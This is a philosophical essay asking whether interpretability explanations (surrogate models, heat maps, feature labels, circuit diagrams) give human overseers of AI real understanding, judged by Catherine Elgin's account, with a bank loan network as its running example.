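# Do Interpretability Explanations Give Human Overseers Understanding? A Test by Catherine Elgin's Account

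## What overseers are shown and what they are asked to understand

Interpretability research tries to show people why a trained AI model behaves as it does. Its products include heat maps laid over images, labels for patterns of activity inside a network, diagrams of how those patterns affect one another, and the reasons a language model gives for its own answers. Many of these are shown to overseers, the people who must judge whether others may rely on an AI system or whether someone should correct or stop it.

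An overseer may come to understand the model better through such an explanation, or may take it on trust because it comes from a respectable source or sounds right, without being able to reason with it or check it. The two can look much alike from the outside. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, offers a standard for telling them apart. On her account, someone understands something when they hold a body of mutually supporting commitments that answers to the facts and that they can use, even if some of the commitments are not strictly true. Allowing for commitments that are not strictly true matters here because nearly every explanation of a large network simplifies it.

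### Why a trained network is opaque

Most of the systems in question are deep neural networks, whose smallest parts are easy to understand. A network consists of units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and, if the sum passes a threshold, sends a number on. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and applies a fixed function to the sum. For example, with inputs of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so a unit with a threshold of zero sends nothing on.

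Fleisher (2022) explains in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that the difficulty is partly one of size, since some networks have hundreds of billions of connections. Another part of the difficulty is that no programmer chooses the weights. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Even in an ordinary program with millions of lines, somebody wrote each line for a reason that a colleague could ask about, but nobody had a reason for giving one particular connection a weight of, say, 0.137.

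The makers of a network know how its units work, how its layers connect and which procedure trained it, but they often cannot say what a given unit or layer contributes to a result. Fleisher calls this gap between the parts of a model and the features of the world it tracks "link uncertainty," a term from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. Closing the gap would not remove all of the opacity, Fleisher adds, because what the network tracks may look to people like an arbitrary combination of features. A loan model might respond to some blend of account age, December spending and the length of the employer's name. A person who learned this might still find the model's decisions baffling.

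Companies also keep their code secret, and many people who have to judge a system lack the training to follow even a simple one. Disclosure can end the secrecy and teaching can provide the training, but neither removes the opacity that the developers themselves face.

One response is to avoid such networks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that for many tasks a decision tree or a linear formula, whose workings people can read directly, predicts about as well as a deep network. Fleisher agrees that where this is true, there is strong reason to prefer the simpler model. Credit scoring may well be such a task. For image recognition and translation, many developers think that giving up deep networks means a real loss of accuracy, so overseers of those systems have to work with explanations produced after the fact.

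### Who oversees, and what they decide

Developers decide whether a model is fit to release and, when it misbehaves, whether to retrain it or restrict its use. They need to know what produced a fault, because otherwise a repair may remove the symptom and leave the cause. An auditor, who works outside the development team and often outside the company, judges whether the developer's claims about the model are true, such as a claim that a credit model does not use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

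Operators, such as loan officers and radiologists, use the model in their work. They decide case by case, often in minutes, whether to act on an output, overrule it or report the system as faulty. Regulators decide whether a kind of system may go on the market, under what conditions, and when it must be withdrawn. They seldom look at single outputs.

These people only partly overlap with the groups Fleisher wants AI systems to be understandable to: developers, deployers and, most importantly, the people affected by the decisions. A refused applicant, for example, wants to know how to contest the refusal or do better next time, while the system's overseer has to ask whether it will keep refusing similar applicants for bad reasons.

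One explanation is unlikely to serve every overseer. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, and complains that many AI researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. *Beyond transparency*, an article on governments' use of algorithms, examines two remedies, opening systems to inspection and telling people what would have changed a decision. It concludes that both create problematic relationships of dependence among AI experts, officials and the public. Overseers also need room to act. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, a post by a researcher on explainable AI and justice, makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, arguing that human oversight under the Act takes more than receiving an explanation.

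### The explanations they receive

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. LIME, for instance, fits a linear formula to a network's behaviour on inputs close to a single case and gives the overseer a short list of the factors that weighed most. A heat map similarly colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output. One way to find these regions is to cover one part of the image at a time and record how the output changes.

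Other explanations concern the inside of the network. Researchers can pick one unit and collect the images or passages of text that activate it most strongly, or generate an image that does so. The overseer looks through the examples and tries to work out what they have in common, such as curves or dogs' faces.

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers instead study features, which are patterns of activity that they take to stand for something, such as a topic or an object. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of this work, formally defines a feature as a direction in the network's activation space, meaning a particular proportion in which many units are active together. The overseer usually sees only a short label, such as "legal language", written by a person or another AI model.

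A circuit diagram uses boxes and arrows to show how features connect, so an overseer can follow how one feature strengthens another until the effect reaches the output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and define a circuit as the minimal part of that graph responsible for a given task.

Overseers can also ask a language model for an explanation, and it will produce a few sentences of reasons in ordinary language. Páez noted in 2019, before chatbots were common, that verbal explanations come closer than any other kind to everyday causal explanations, but that their plausibility does not make them true. One group of researchers whom Páez quotes was content to call them rationalizations, because people accept rationalizations from one another and learn something from them.

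Most of these explanations cover one output or one part of a model. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that this divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which safety requires. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can follow and produces most labelled features and circuit diagrams. This approach has not yet explained whole systems either. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who favour it, concede that its usual tasks of locating features and discovering circuits fall short of a holistic understanding. Crook (2025), in *Understanding and the Black Box Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that mechanistic explanations can be detailed but take a great deal of time and labour.

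All this work on the inside of networks assumes that humans can understand the algorithms that allow a network to generalise from its training examples. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Páez (2019) came close to denying it, holding that nobody could trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths through its hidden layers. That claim now looks too strong, since circuit researchers have traced some of these paths in both small and more complex models. But the principle is a conjecture about networks in general, and a few successful tracings do not establish it. If it fails for some behaviour, better tools will not enable an overseer to understand that behaviour.

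### Understanding one output and understanding the system

Understanding a model takes more than understanding why it produced one output. Philosophers use the term "objectual understanding" for the understanding of a subject matter or system as a whole, including how its parts depend on one another. An operator dealing with a single refused application usually asks only why the model produced that output, while a regulator deciding whether a product may stay on sale needs something closer to objectual understanding.

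Understanding why a model made a particular decision may require understanding the model to some degree. Páez imagines someone who has often heard on television that greenhouse gases cause most of global warming but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming, but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity ceased, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Answering those questions requires some familiarity with the atmosphere as a system. Páez follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in concluding that understanding why something happened is objectual understanding on a local scale.

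Páez argues that tools that let a user change an input and watch the output move yield only generalizations from a small set of cases, whereas real counterfactual reasoning depends on knowing how the model works. This seems too strict, and it is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the same paper, which counts adjusting a lever and observing the effects as a way of beginning to understand a system. An overseer who has tried a few hundred variations on loan applications may predict the next result quite well if the application resembles the others, but has no reason to expect the pattern to hold elsewhere. That may be enough for a loan officer who sees only ordinary applicants, but it is probably not enough for a regulator.

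An overseer can also understand an explanation perfectly and still understand very little about the model. A linear formula with five terms takes a minute to master, but whether it gives the overseer any knowledge of the network depends on how the two are related, which can't be determined from the formula alone. Crook and Kaestner discuss a related confusion in neuroscience, where critics worry that researchers who model the brain with deep networks gain predictive power but lose understanding. They reply that these critics equate the intelligibility of a model with understanding of the phenomenon it models. Researchers may still learn something about the brain from an opaque model. In interpretability, the network is itself the phenomenon, and an overseer may learn nothing about it from a transparent explanation. Páez therefore requires that users of a surrogate know where it is reliable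 and where it fails.

Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* lists pragmatic understanding, which is roughly being able to do something, alongside the explanatory and objectual kinds. To see why this matters for oversight, suppose a bank's network refuses a loan and two overseers receive the same explanation, a list from a surrogate model on which debts at 46% of income count most heavily against the applicant and a short time in the current job comes next. The first overseer says that the network would probably have approved the loan with debts at 35%, that another year in the job would not have been enough by itself, and that none of this carries over to self-employed applicants, because the surrogate's makers fitted it to salaried ones. The second says that the network refused the loan because of high debts and a short time in the job, and when a colleague asks what would have changed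 the result, reads out the list again. Does the explanation give the first overseer an understanding of the network, and does it give the second anything more than a statement to take on trust?

Both overseers might well give the explanation the same marks for clarity on a questionnaire. The bank can learn more by rerunning the application through the network with lower debts. If the network still refuses, the first overseer spoke fluently about the explanation without getting the network right. If it approves, that overseer has got something right about this network, but only for salaried applicants similar to this one. That result would not answer the regulator's question about the system as a whole.

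### Philosophers on explainable AI

By 2019 philosophers had connected explainable AI, the wider field that includes interpretability, with theories of understanding. Páez argued that year that the field should aim at understanding and give up on explanation in the strict sense, which requires truth. He drew on Elgin's idea that a representation can help people understand without being entirely faithful. Fleisher later proposed defining transparency, interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding. In 2024 Sara Mann applied Elgin's theory of exemplification, which describes how an example makes some of its own features noticeable, to the images that explain image classifiers. Crook's view that understanding consists in abilities is closest to the loan case, because abilities can be tested.

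Elgin does not appear to have written about AI, and none of the twelve chapter titles in her latest book, *Epistemic Ecology* (2025), mentions it. The book still clearly has something to offer a theory of oversight. It treats people who seek understanding as agents rather than onlookers, and the positions they accept as starting points for improvement. One chapter is about taking other people's word, and another is about models as "felicitous falsehoods", inaccurate representations that help people see something real.

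*Understanding* (2026), a paper on automation and on assurance (showing that a system is fit to use), adopts Elgin's picture of understanding as a woven fabric of commitments and contrasts it with a thin "golden thread" from evidence to conclusion. Applying her account to the oversight of automated systems needs some care, because her examples come from science, mathematics and the arts, where people can spend years testing one commitment against another. A loan officer may have only a few minutes for each case and seldom finds out whether the judgement was right.

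## Elgin's account of understanding

Elgin has been developing her account of understanding for about thirty years. In *Considered Judgment* (1996), she described how people can start from opinions with only a little in their favour and revise them into a system they can endorse. One reason she puts understanding, not knowledge, at the centre of her theory is that knowledge requires truth, but scientists constantly use models that are strictly false. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), she argued that a theory that ties understanding to truth as tightly as knowledge cannot adequately account for scientists' work. *True Enough* (2017) presents the full account, which she develops further in *Epistemic Ecology* (2025).

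Elgin's main concern is objectual understanding. In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), she distinguishes it from propositional understanding, which a single sentence can express. She defines understanding, "at a first approximation", as "an epistemic commitment to a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information". That information must be based on fact and responsive to reasons or evidence. It must also let people draw nontrivial inferences, argue about the topic and perhaps act. *Understanding*, the 2026 paper on assurance, compares her definition with a standard definition of an assurance case, the documented argument that a system is dependable enough for a given use.

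A document can contain an understanding of its subject even if no one has read it. In *Replies*, a response to her critics, Elgin (2020) points out that the theory of evolution offers an understanding of the diversity of life, and that books and journals contain this understanding. But a reader has that understanding only if they accept the theory and can use it. Likewise, an interpretability report stored on a bank's server can contain an understanding that the bank's staff lack.

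### Commitments and acceptance

A commitment can be anything a person relies on when thinking about a subject. Briesen (2021), in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*, explains that some commitments are about the subject itself, while others are about how to investigate it and what standards to apply. A loan officer who works with the bank's network relies on the claim that high debts count heavily against applicants. The officer also relies on the category "self-employed", the method of changing one figure and running the application again, and some standard for what makes a refusal unfair. Elgin (1999), in *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*, gave methods, standards and categories the same importance as facts, and thought it slightly silly to list the facts that every fourth grader should know.

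In Elgin's account, some commitments are not sentences. Briesen sees difficulties in this idea because it is not obvious what it means to be committed to something that cannot be true or false. But the idea suits many of the explanations that overseers receive. A heat map, for example, is a picture, and turning it into a list of sentences would lose much of what it shows.

For Elgin, commitment involves acceptance, which the philosopher L. J. Cohen distinguished from conviction. People who are convinced of a claim normally feel that it is true when they think about it, whereas people who accept a claim have a policy of using it. *Elgin on understanding* (Gordon, 2019) quotes a passage from *True Enough* in which people accept a claim if they are willing to reason from it, act on it or adopt it as a rule "when one's ends are cognitive" (roughly, when they are trying to find something out).

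Acceptance does not require conviction. An engineer can use the ideal gas law to calculate the pressure in a tank without feeling that the law is exactly true, since no real gas obeys it exactly. Physicists can accept both a model of the atomic nucleus as a liquid drop and a model of it as a rigid shell. Nothing could literally be both, but Elgin sees no contradiction in accepting both models, because physicists use each only within limits and know that it is not literally true.

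The condition about cognitive ends excludes much official behaviour. Elgin describes jurors who have seen evidence that the court later rules inadmissible. They may have good reason to believe the defendant is guilty and still be right to acquit, because a trial has aims besides finding out what happened. Similarly, an auditor who approves every model whose paperwork is complete may be following the rules, but has not accepted any explanation in Elgin's sense.

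### Reflective equilibrium

Commitments that have little support individually can support one another. Elgin (2005), in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, illustrates this with the theft of a student's Latin book. Three other students may have seen the thief, but one is usually busy proving theorems in her head, another often forgets his glasses and the third is a habitual liar. Yet all three describe a thief with spiked green hair. They never speak to one another, so they did not conspire, and nobody's stereotype of a textbook thief includes green hair. The best explanation of their agreement is therefore that they are right.

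A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each witness is right half the time and otherwise picks at random from twenty wrong descriptions, and that the chance of a green-haired thief was one in a thousand before anyone spoke. A witness reports green hair with probability 1/2 if the thief has it and 1/2 × 1/20 = 1/40 if not, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 20. One report raises the probability from 0.1% to about 2%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 20³ = 8,000 and raise it to about 89%. If two of the witnesses had copied the third, the probability would still be about 2%. An overseer who has three matching explanations of a refused loan should therefore ask whether they all came from the same surrogate model.

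Some of the evidence conflicts with the students' story. A near-sighted geometry teacher reports a young man in a green hat, a hall monitor insists that the corridor was empty, and the classics teacher doubts that any student wants a Latin book enough to steal it. Elgin examines these reports as critically as the others. The geometry teacher cannot imagine green hair, so she could have mistaken it for a hat, and her report, once corrected, supports the story. The monitor sometimes slips out for a cigarette and could have missed the thief. The classics teacher's doubt is reasonable, but the book is missing from a locker, and theft explains that better than any available alternative.

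Adjustments of this kind lead towards what Elgin, following John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, calls reflective equilibrium. Commitments are in equilibrium when each is reasonable given the rest. The equilibrium is reflective when the whole system is at least as reasonable as any available alternative, in light of the commitments people had some reason to hold before they built it. Elgin calls these earlier commitments "initially tenable". If something seems true to a person, that gives them a slight reason to credit it, but further evidence can easily cancel that reason.

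People may revise their standards of evidence along with their other opinions. They may also add a commitment that has no evidence of its own, as physicists accepted the positron because they already accepted the electron and expected nature to be symmetrical. Suppose a loan officer thinks that the network ignores postcodes, then finds a postcode high on the list of reasons for a refusal. The officer could distrust the list, give up the old opinion, or suspect that the postcode stands in for local house prices. Which response is reasonable depends on what else the officer has learned about the network and the method that produced the list.

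### The tether

It is easy to make up a coherent explanation. Gordon adapts a case from the philosopher Wayne Riggs in which your friend is terrified of water and you cannot understand why. You invent a childhood in which your friend's parents once punished them harshly near water. The parts of the story fit together, and you can draw inferences from it, but you still do not understand the fear. If you then find evidence that the events really happened as you imagined, you may well understand it, although the story is the same as before.

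Gordon uses the case to support what she calls the Endorsement Thesis: people who understand a topic through some body of information must endorse that information. At first you only imagined the story, so you had not endorsed it. But the case also shows that understanding requires evidence. If you had grown fond of the story and begun to rely on it, you would have endorsed it but still not understood your friend. Riggs uses the term "intelligibility" for a grasp of how ideas fit together, whether or not they are true, and Stephen Grimm calls it "subjective understanding". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* suggests that it may not count as understanding at all. An overseer could easily gain such a grasp from a neat explanation that has nothing to do with the network.

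Elgin makes a similar point about *Middlemarch*, which is far more coherent than the scraps of testimony about the Latin book. Its coherence comes from the novelist's skill and is no reason to think the events took place. She concludes that coherence supports a set of claims only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the claims are at least roughly true. An overseer can apply the same test to an explanation of a network, which may be coherent because the network works as described or because the explanation's author, human or machine, is good at writing coherent explanations.

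Observation provides much of the tether to fact, but Elgin thinks any kind of observation can be questioned. People learn from experience that peripheral vision is less reliable than looking straight at something, and someone who learns they are colour-blind stops relying on certain judgements of colour. Similarly, scientists give weight to the output of a radio telescope or an MRI scanner because they understand what it detects, how it does so and why they should trust it.

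Reliability is not enough for Elgin if nobody understands it. Even accurate premonitions would carry little weight if people had no reason to trust them. This is a demanding standard for interpretability methods, which are detectors of a kind. If a heat-map tool is accurate but the overseer does not know why and has seen no record of its successes, it only weakly tethers the overseer's opinions to the network.

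Several readers have found Elgin unclear about what the tether requires. The reviewer of *True Enough* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called Elgin's position on truth "somewhat vague and ambiguous", because she wants understanding to answer to the facts but makes acceptability depend on reflective equilibrium, regardless of whether the representation is true. Baumberger and Brun require that enough of the commitments in reflective equilibrium have some credibility apart from their coherence. Elgin replies that many do, but that not every added commitment needs such credibility, and gives the positron as an example. She agrees with Baumberger and Brun that reflective equilibrium is not enough for a person to understand a topic.

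Her early work with Goodman, her teacher, makes the question harder. Goodman denied that a single reality lies behind people's different descriptions of the world, and according to Briesen, Elgin endorsed his views in their 1988 book. Briesen thinks her later arguments can hold without this doctrine. They must hold without it to apply to oversight, because how a network treats the next applicant does not depend on how the overseer describes the network. The vagueness about facts is also less of a problem for oversight than for ancient history, since an overseer can often run the network again and see what happens.

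### Grasp as know-how

Philosophers often say that understanding something requires "grasping" how pieces of information are connected, but they find it hard to explain grasping without another metaphor. Elgin explains it largely as know-how. People who understand a topic know how to draw the inferences and take the actions that their commitments support. In *True Enough* she adds that know-how is an achievement and involves doing something well or correctly, so a mere habit does not qualify.

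Elgin gives the example of a woman from a small town in Kansas who is driving in New York City. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right on red unless a sign forbids it, but New York City does not. The woman does not know about this exception, but she waits at every red light because the other drivers and the pedestrians seem reckless to her. She would still wait if the city allowed the turn, so she acts in accord with the law but not on account of it. She may know how to drive safely, but she does not know how to obey New York's traffic laws.

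An overseer can be right by accident in the same way. A loan officer who refers every self-employed applicant to a colleague may do so because the surrogate does not cover such applicants, or because their paperwork is tiresome. The referrals would be the same for either reason until the bank adopted a surrogate that covered these applicants.

Gordon objects that know-how cannot consist in following rules, because experts sometimes do something that no existing rule describes. In 1909 Ulrich Salchow became the first skater to attempt a rotating jump in competition, and he surely showed that he knew how to skate. Gordon prefers Ernest Sosa's idea of a competence, a disposition to succeed under the conditions that people care about. Someone who drives perfectly on solid ice but swerves dangerously on a dry road lacks the competence to drive a car. Elgin answers that rules leave room for invention,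 as they do for new strategies in chess. She adds that if Salchow did break a rule, he showed the authorities a kind of excellence that gave them a reason to change it.

Elgin's reply deals with the skater, but Sosa's idea may be more useful for oversight. There are few settled rules for reading explanations of neural networks, and people often learn from examples chosen for their clarity. An overseer who does well on those examples but badly on ordinary cases is rather like the driver on the ice.

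Elgin does not require people to put their understanding into words. She borrows Peter Lipton's example of a student who can use an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, to show why some planets seem at times to move backwards, but cannot explain it in words. To rule out luck, a teacher could ask the student to show what would happen if Mercury were a bit further from the sun. If the student keeps getting such demonstrations right, Elgin sees no reason to deny that the student understands. Baumberger and Brun do require the ability to explain, a requirement Elgin regards as a bias. An operator could pass her test by skilfully adjusting inputs and predicting the results, but a regulator, who has to give reasons for a ban, would also need to put that understanding into words.

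Nobody can draw every inference a theory supports, so the account also needs some idea of how much is enough. Gordon suggests that people must be able to draw the central inferences, the ones on which many others depend. A chemist with a mental block about one obscure element still understands chemistry, but one who doesn't know how to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen probably doesn't, because that failure would come with many others. By the same standard, an overseer need not know what a network does with every unusual applicant, but should know what happens when an ordinary applicant's debts go up.

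### Understanding without endorsement

Gordon supports the Endorsement Thesis with the fear-of-water case, then gives an apparent counterexample adapted from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella is a devout Christian and a professor who teaches advanced seminars on evolution. She follows the scientific journals, and her students and colleagues admire her grasp of how the theory fits together. She believes the theory is false, though she admits that the scientific evidence for it is overwhelming and that her belief in creation rests on faith. It seems odd to deny that Stella understands evolution, even though she does not endorse it.

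Gordon rejects one possible defense of Elgin, that Stella accepts evolution without being convinced of it, just as the engineer accepts the gas law. Stella reasons from the theory only in the classroom, and Gordon assumes that she treats it as false everywhere else. Gordon compares her to someone who is inclined to believe that their mother loves them, but only when talking to a therapist, and who therefore has no general disposition to believe it.

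Elgin answers the objection by distinguishing a theory from what it is about. Stella understands the theory of evolution as a literary scholar understands *Paradise Lost*, or as a historian of science understands the theory of phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off, but she does not understand how life on earth became diverse. Gordon had anticipated a reply like this and doubted that it was fair to Stella, whose theory, unlike astrology, is tethered to the facts.

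Elgin's comparison seems too harsh. Stella thinks there is overwhelming evidence for evolution, while a literary scholar does not think this about the events of *Paradise Lost*. The case also leaves out how Stella would plan a course of antibiotics to prevent resistant bacteria from taking over. If she reasoned from natural selection, she would be using the theory to deal with the world, and Elgin would have some reason to count her as accepting it. If she refused to, the distinction between understanding the theory and understanding living things would seem much more reasonable.

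Some people who oversee AI systems are probably like Stella. An auditor may be able to work through every arrow of a circuit diagram in a training session, but consider such diagrams worthless and ignore them when judging a model. On Elgin's account, this auditor understands the diagram but does not understand the model through it, even if there are good reasons for ignoring it.

### Acceptance and trust

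In ordinary English, accepting an explanation can mean believing it without question, but Elgin uses the word for something that understanding requires. Accepting an explanation in her sense is therefore no failing in an overseer. The failing to worry about is taking an explanation on trust, as the overseer in the loan case did when they could only repeat the list of factors.

The wording of *True Enough* that Gordon quotes mentions only willingness. By that wording, the overseer might have counted as accepting the list, since someone who cannot reason with a list of factors may still be willing to copy it into a refusal letter. Elgin's later descriptions are stricter. In 2020 she wrote that acceptance takes ability as well as willingness, and according to the New Books Network's introduction to *Epistemic Ecology*, that book treats acceptance as an active attitude that essentially involves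 reflection and assessment. Feeling confident does not meet either condition.

### Degrees of understanding

Understanding comes in degrees. It can vary in breadth, depth, facticity (how closely a person's commitments match the facts) and how well the person judges the relative significance of those facts. Someone may do well in one respect and badly in another. A person who memorised the exact values of ten thousand weights in a network would have a lot of accurate information but almost no understanding of the network.

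Breadth depends on how much of the subject the commitments cover. Elgin discusses an example from Finnur Dellsén, in which separate histories of emigration from northern and southern Europe give a poorer understanding than one history of emigration from the whole continent. Depth depends on how closely the commitments connect and how much a person can infer from them. A developer looking for the cause of one fault can manage with a narrow, deep understanding, but a regulator needs breadth.

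Elgin illustrates facticity with a second grader who thinks that human beings descended from apes. Biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Elgin credits the child with some grasp of evolution, but philosophers who think understanding is factive would object that the child's central claim is false.

To judge significance, a person has to know which facts matter most. Gordon usefully measures how much a fact matters by how many of the person's predictions would go wrong if they were mistaken about it. Someone who dates the start of Socialist realism to 1931 instead of 1932 can still reason well about modern Russian history. But someone who wrongly believes that a relative in prison committed a series of murders will be wrong about his character, his reasons for acting as he did and much of what he is likely to do.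 An overseer who gets the fifth factor on a surrogate's list slightly wrong has made a minor error like the first, but not realising that the surrogate leaves out self-employed applicants is a serious error like the second, at least if the bank has many of them.

*Explicating objectual understanding* instead makes sufficient commitment to a theory a precondition, then grades understanding by how well the person can use the theory, how well the theory answers to the facts and how well justified the commitment is. Grading these separately helps identify the right remedy, since an overseer who cannot use a sound explanation needs training, while one who is skilled at using a false explanation needs a better explanation. An examiner could also look for whether the overseer recognises which problems remain unsolved, which Elgin's 1999 paper calls a major part of understanding. An overseer who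 has no further questions about a large network probably does not understand it well.

### What to ask of an explanation

Suppose a supplier gives the bank a new explanation of why its network refuses loans. An overseer who follows Elgin would first compare it with everything else the bank has reason to accept about the network. If income plays no part in the explanation, but approvals have always risen with income in the bank's records, either the explanation is wrong or something else accounts for the pattern. The overseer would also ask what tethers the explanation to this particular network, and whether any result could count against it. If the supplier cannot name one, the explanation may be no better than the story about the friend's fear of water.

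Since Elgin tolerates simplification, the overseer would also ask whether the explanation's inaccuracies make a real pattern easier to see or hide a factor that decides many cases. The overseer would also ask what the explanation exemplifies, in the way that a paint card exemplifies a colour. A few refused applications may be meant as samples of high debt, but if they all come from the same district, the overseer may notice the district instead. The last question is whether this overseer can use the explanation, in the time available, to work out what the network will do with an applicant it has not yet seen.

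## How far an explanation may depart from the truth

Every surrogate model is partly inaccurate, because a model simple enough for an overseer to follow cannot do everything a large network does. On Elgin's account, an overseer may still understand the network through a surrogate, and some inaccuracies are helpful.

### The gas laws

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. Physicists can derive it by treating the molecules as points that take up no space and never attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, corrects both assumptions, where a accounts for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they occupy. The virial equation allows further corrections. For one mole, it is PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …, and physicists can make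 it more precise by adding terms that reflect the forces between molecules in more detail.

How much the corrections matter depends on the conditions. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994. For the same gas at the same temperature in a half-litre container, the two equations give 49.9 and 40.0 bar.

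Physicists keep the ideal gas law although they have better equations. Elgin (2022) explains in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that the law is a felicitous falsehood, useful because of its inaccuracy. When predictions from PV = nRT are accurate for gas in a large container, people learn that the attraction between molecules, though real, is negligible there.

Elgin also makes the stronger claim that people often ought to leave out detail, because too much of it hides patterns. For example, ecologists use the two equations of the Lotka–Volterra model to describe how predators and prey rise and fall together. The number of prey, x, changes at the rate ax − bxy, and the number of predators, y, changes at the rate cxy − dy. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply and eat more of them, and the number of prey falls. Because the equations leave out how any species hunts or breeds, they can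 show what cheetahs and gazelles have in common with starfish and molluscs, or even with predatory lenders and needy borrowers.

Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, says we need idealized models because the world is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks this undervalues them. She compares good models to calculus, which nobody regards as just an aid that a cleverer species could do without. Someone could solve every equation for every dripping tap and still not notice that drops of different liquids have the same shape as they break off.

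The gas laws support the claim about detail less well than the ecology example does. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that physicists who start from the virial equation can still discover that the forces between molecules hardly matter, because the extra terms become vanishingly small in the conditions where the ideal gas law works. Elgin's answer draws on H. P. Grice, who observed that people expect a speaker to give no more information than the occasion requires, so someone who sees a long string of terms will suppose that they all matter. A busy overseer probably would suppose this, but a patient one could do the calculation and see which terms matter.

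Michael Strevens defends idealized models on narrower grounds, arguing that a good idealization distorts only factors that make no difference to what the model explains. When a baseball breaks a window, the ball and the players' shouts both make the glass vibrate, but only the ball makes a difference to whether it breaks, so an explanation can misdescribe the shouts without harm. Elgin objects that this account permits idealization without explaining why it is an advantage. However, *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) quotes a passage in which Strevens says that an idealized explanation is better than an accurate one because it correctly shows that certain factors make no difference.

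Elgin and Strevens still disagree about the predator and prey equations, which Strevens considers incomplete until someone adds the mechanism. His standard is useful for oversight because people can check whether a simplification meets it by putting the neglected factor back and seeing whether the result changes. Elgin's standard depends more on the purpose, so the same simplification can suit a regulator looking for a pattern across many systems but not a developer who has to find the mechanism behind one fault.

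### Whether the central claims must be true

Most philosophers accept that people can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about it, but they disagree about which beliefs can be false. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that the central ones must be true, a moderate form of the view that understanding is factive.

Elgin argues against this using the history of astronomy. Copernicus held that the earth travels round the sun in a circle. This false claim was central to his theory, yet people who gave up Ptolemy's earth-centred system for his came to understand the heavens better. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and Newton replaced the ellipse with a less regular path. A defender of Kvanvig could say that we credit Copernicus with understanding only as a courtesy. Elgin rejects this because the intellectual gain was too great, and Gordon agrees with her.

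Gordon thinks Kvanvig's requirement can survive if people are more careful about what Copernicus understood. Copernicus understood how the earth moves in relation to the sun, but not the cosmos. Nobody today understands the cosmos either, since physicists think about 70% of it is dark energy, which nobody understands. The error Gordon has in mind, Copernicus's belief that the sun stays at a fixed point in absolute space, spoils few predictions about the earth and the sun. Gordon measures how central a belief is by counting the predictions that would go wrong if it were false, so this belief is not central to the subject of how the earth moves in relation to the sun.

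This deals with the false belief about the sun's position but not the one about the circular orbit, which is about the smaller subject itself. Gordon could answer that the belief in a circular orbit also leads to few wrong predictions, because the earth's orbit is very nearly circular. But then the factive view becomes rather easy to satisfy, since people can keep shrinking the subject until no false belief is central to it. Shrinking the subject is still a useful habit in oversight. An overseer rarely understands a large network as a whole, but may well understand how it treats salaried applicants with ordinary debts.

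Ross defends a stricter view, on which false beliefs are never part of understanding and can at most lead people to true ones. Suppose a man in a London bar says he is from Helsinki, when he is from the neighbouring city of Espoo. The bartender acquires one false belief but several true ones, such as that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters, and might have learned less if the man had said Espoo. Ross argues that Elgin's child who thinks humans descended from apes likewise picks up true beliefs, such as that humans had non-human ancestors, and that the child's understanding consists only of those true beliefs.

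To support this, Ross compares two children who both accept the claim about apes. One thinks the change was gradual, and the other thinks it happened overnight. The first child clearly understands evolution better. Ross then imagines two children who share all the relevant true beliefs. If one of them learns that humans descended from apes, and infers nothing else that is true, that child seems to understand evolution no better than before.

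If the false belief enables the child to infer new truths but the child has not yet done so, Ross holds that the child has gained only a capacity to understand more. Elgin has good reason to object, because on her account the ability to draw the right inferences is a large part of understanding. An operator with a good surrogate has not yet worked out what the network will do with each of next week's applicants, but can do so when they arrive. It seems odd to deny that this ability counts towards understanding until the operator has used it.

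Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, argues that every useful falsehood has a true counterpart that is at least as useful. Instead of accepting PV = nRT, a chemist can believe that PV is approximately nRT, or that the law holds in the limit as pressure approaches zero. Elgin had already considered proposals like these, and objects that some idealizations are not even approximately true, such as the claim that gas molecules have no size. She also thinks that stating a law with an explicit restriction suggests, by Grice's principle, that the law is useless elsewhere. Snell's law of refraction, for example, is strictly accurate only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction. Most materials are not like that, but the law is often nearly right for them.

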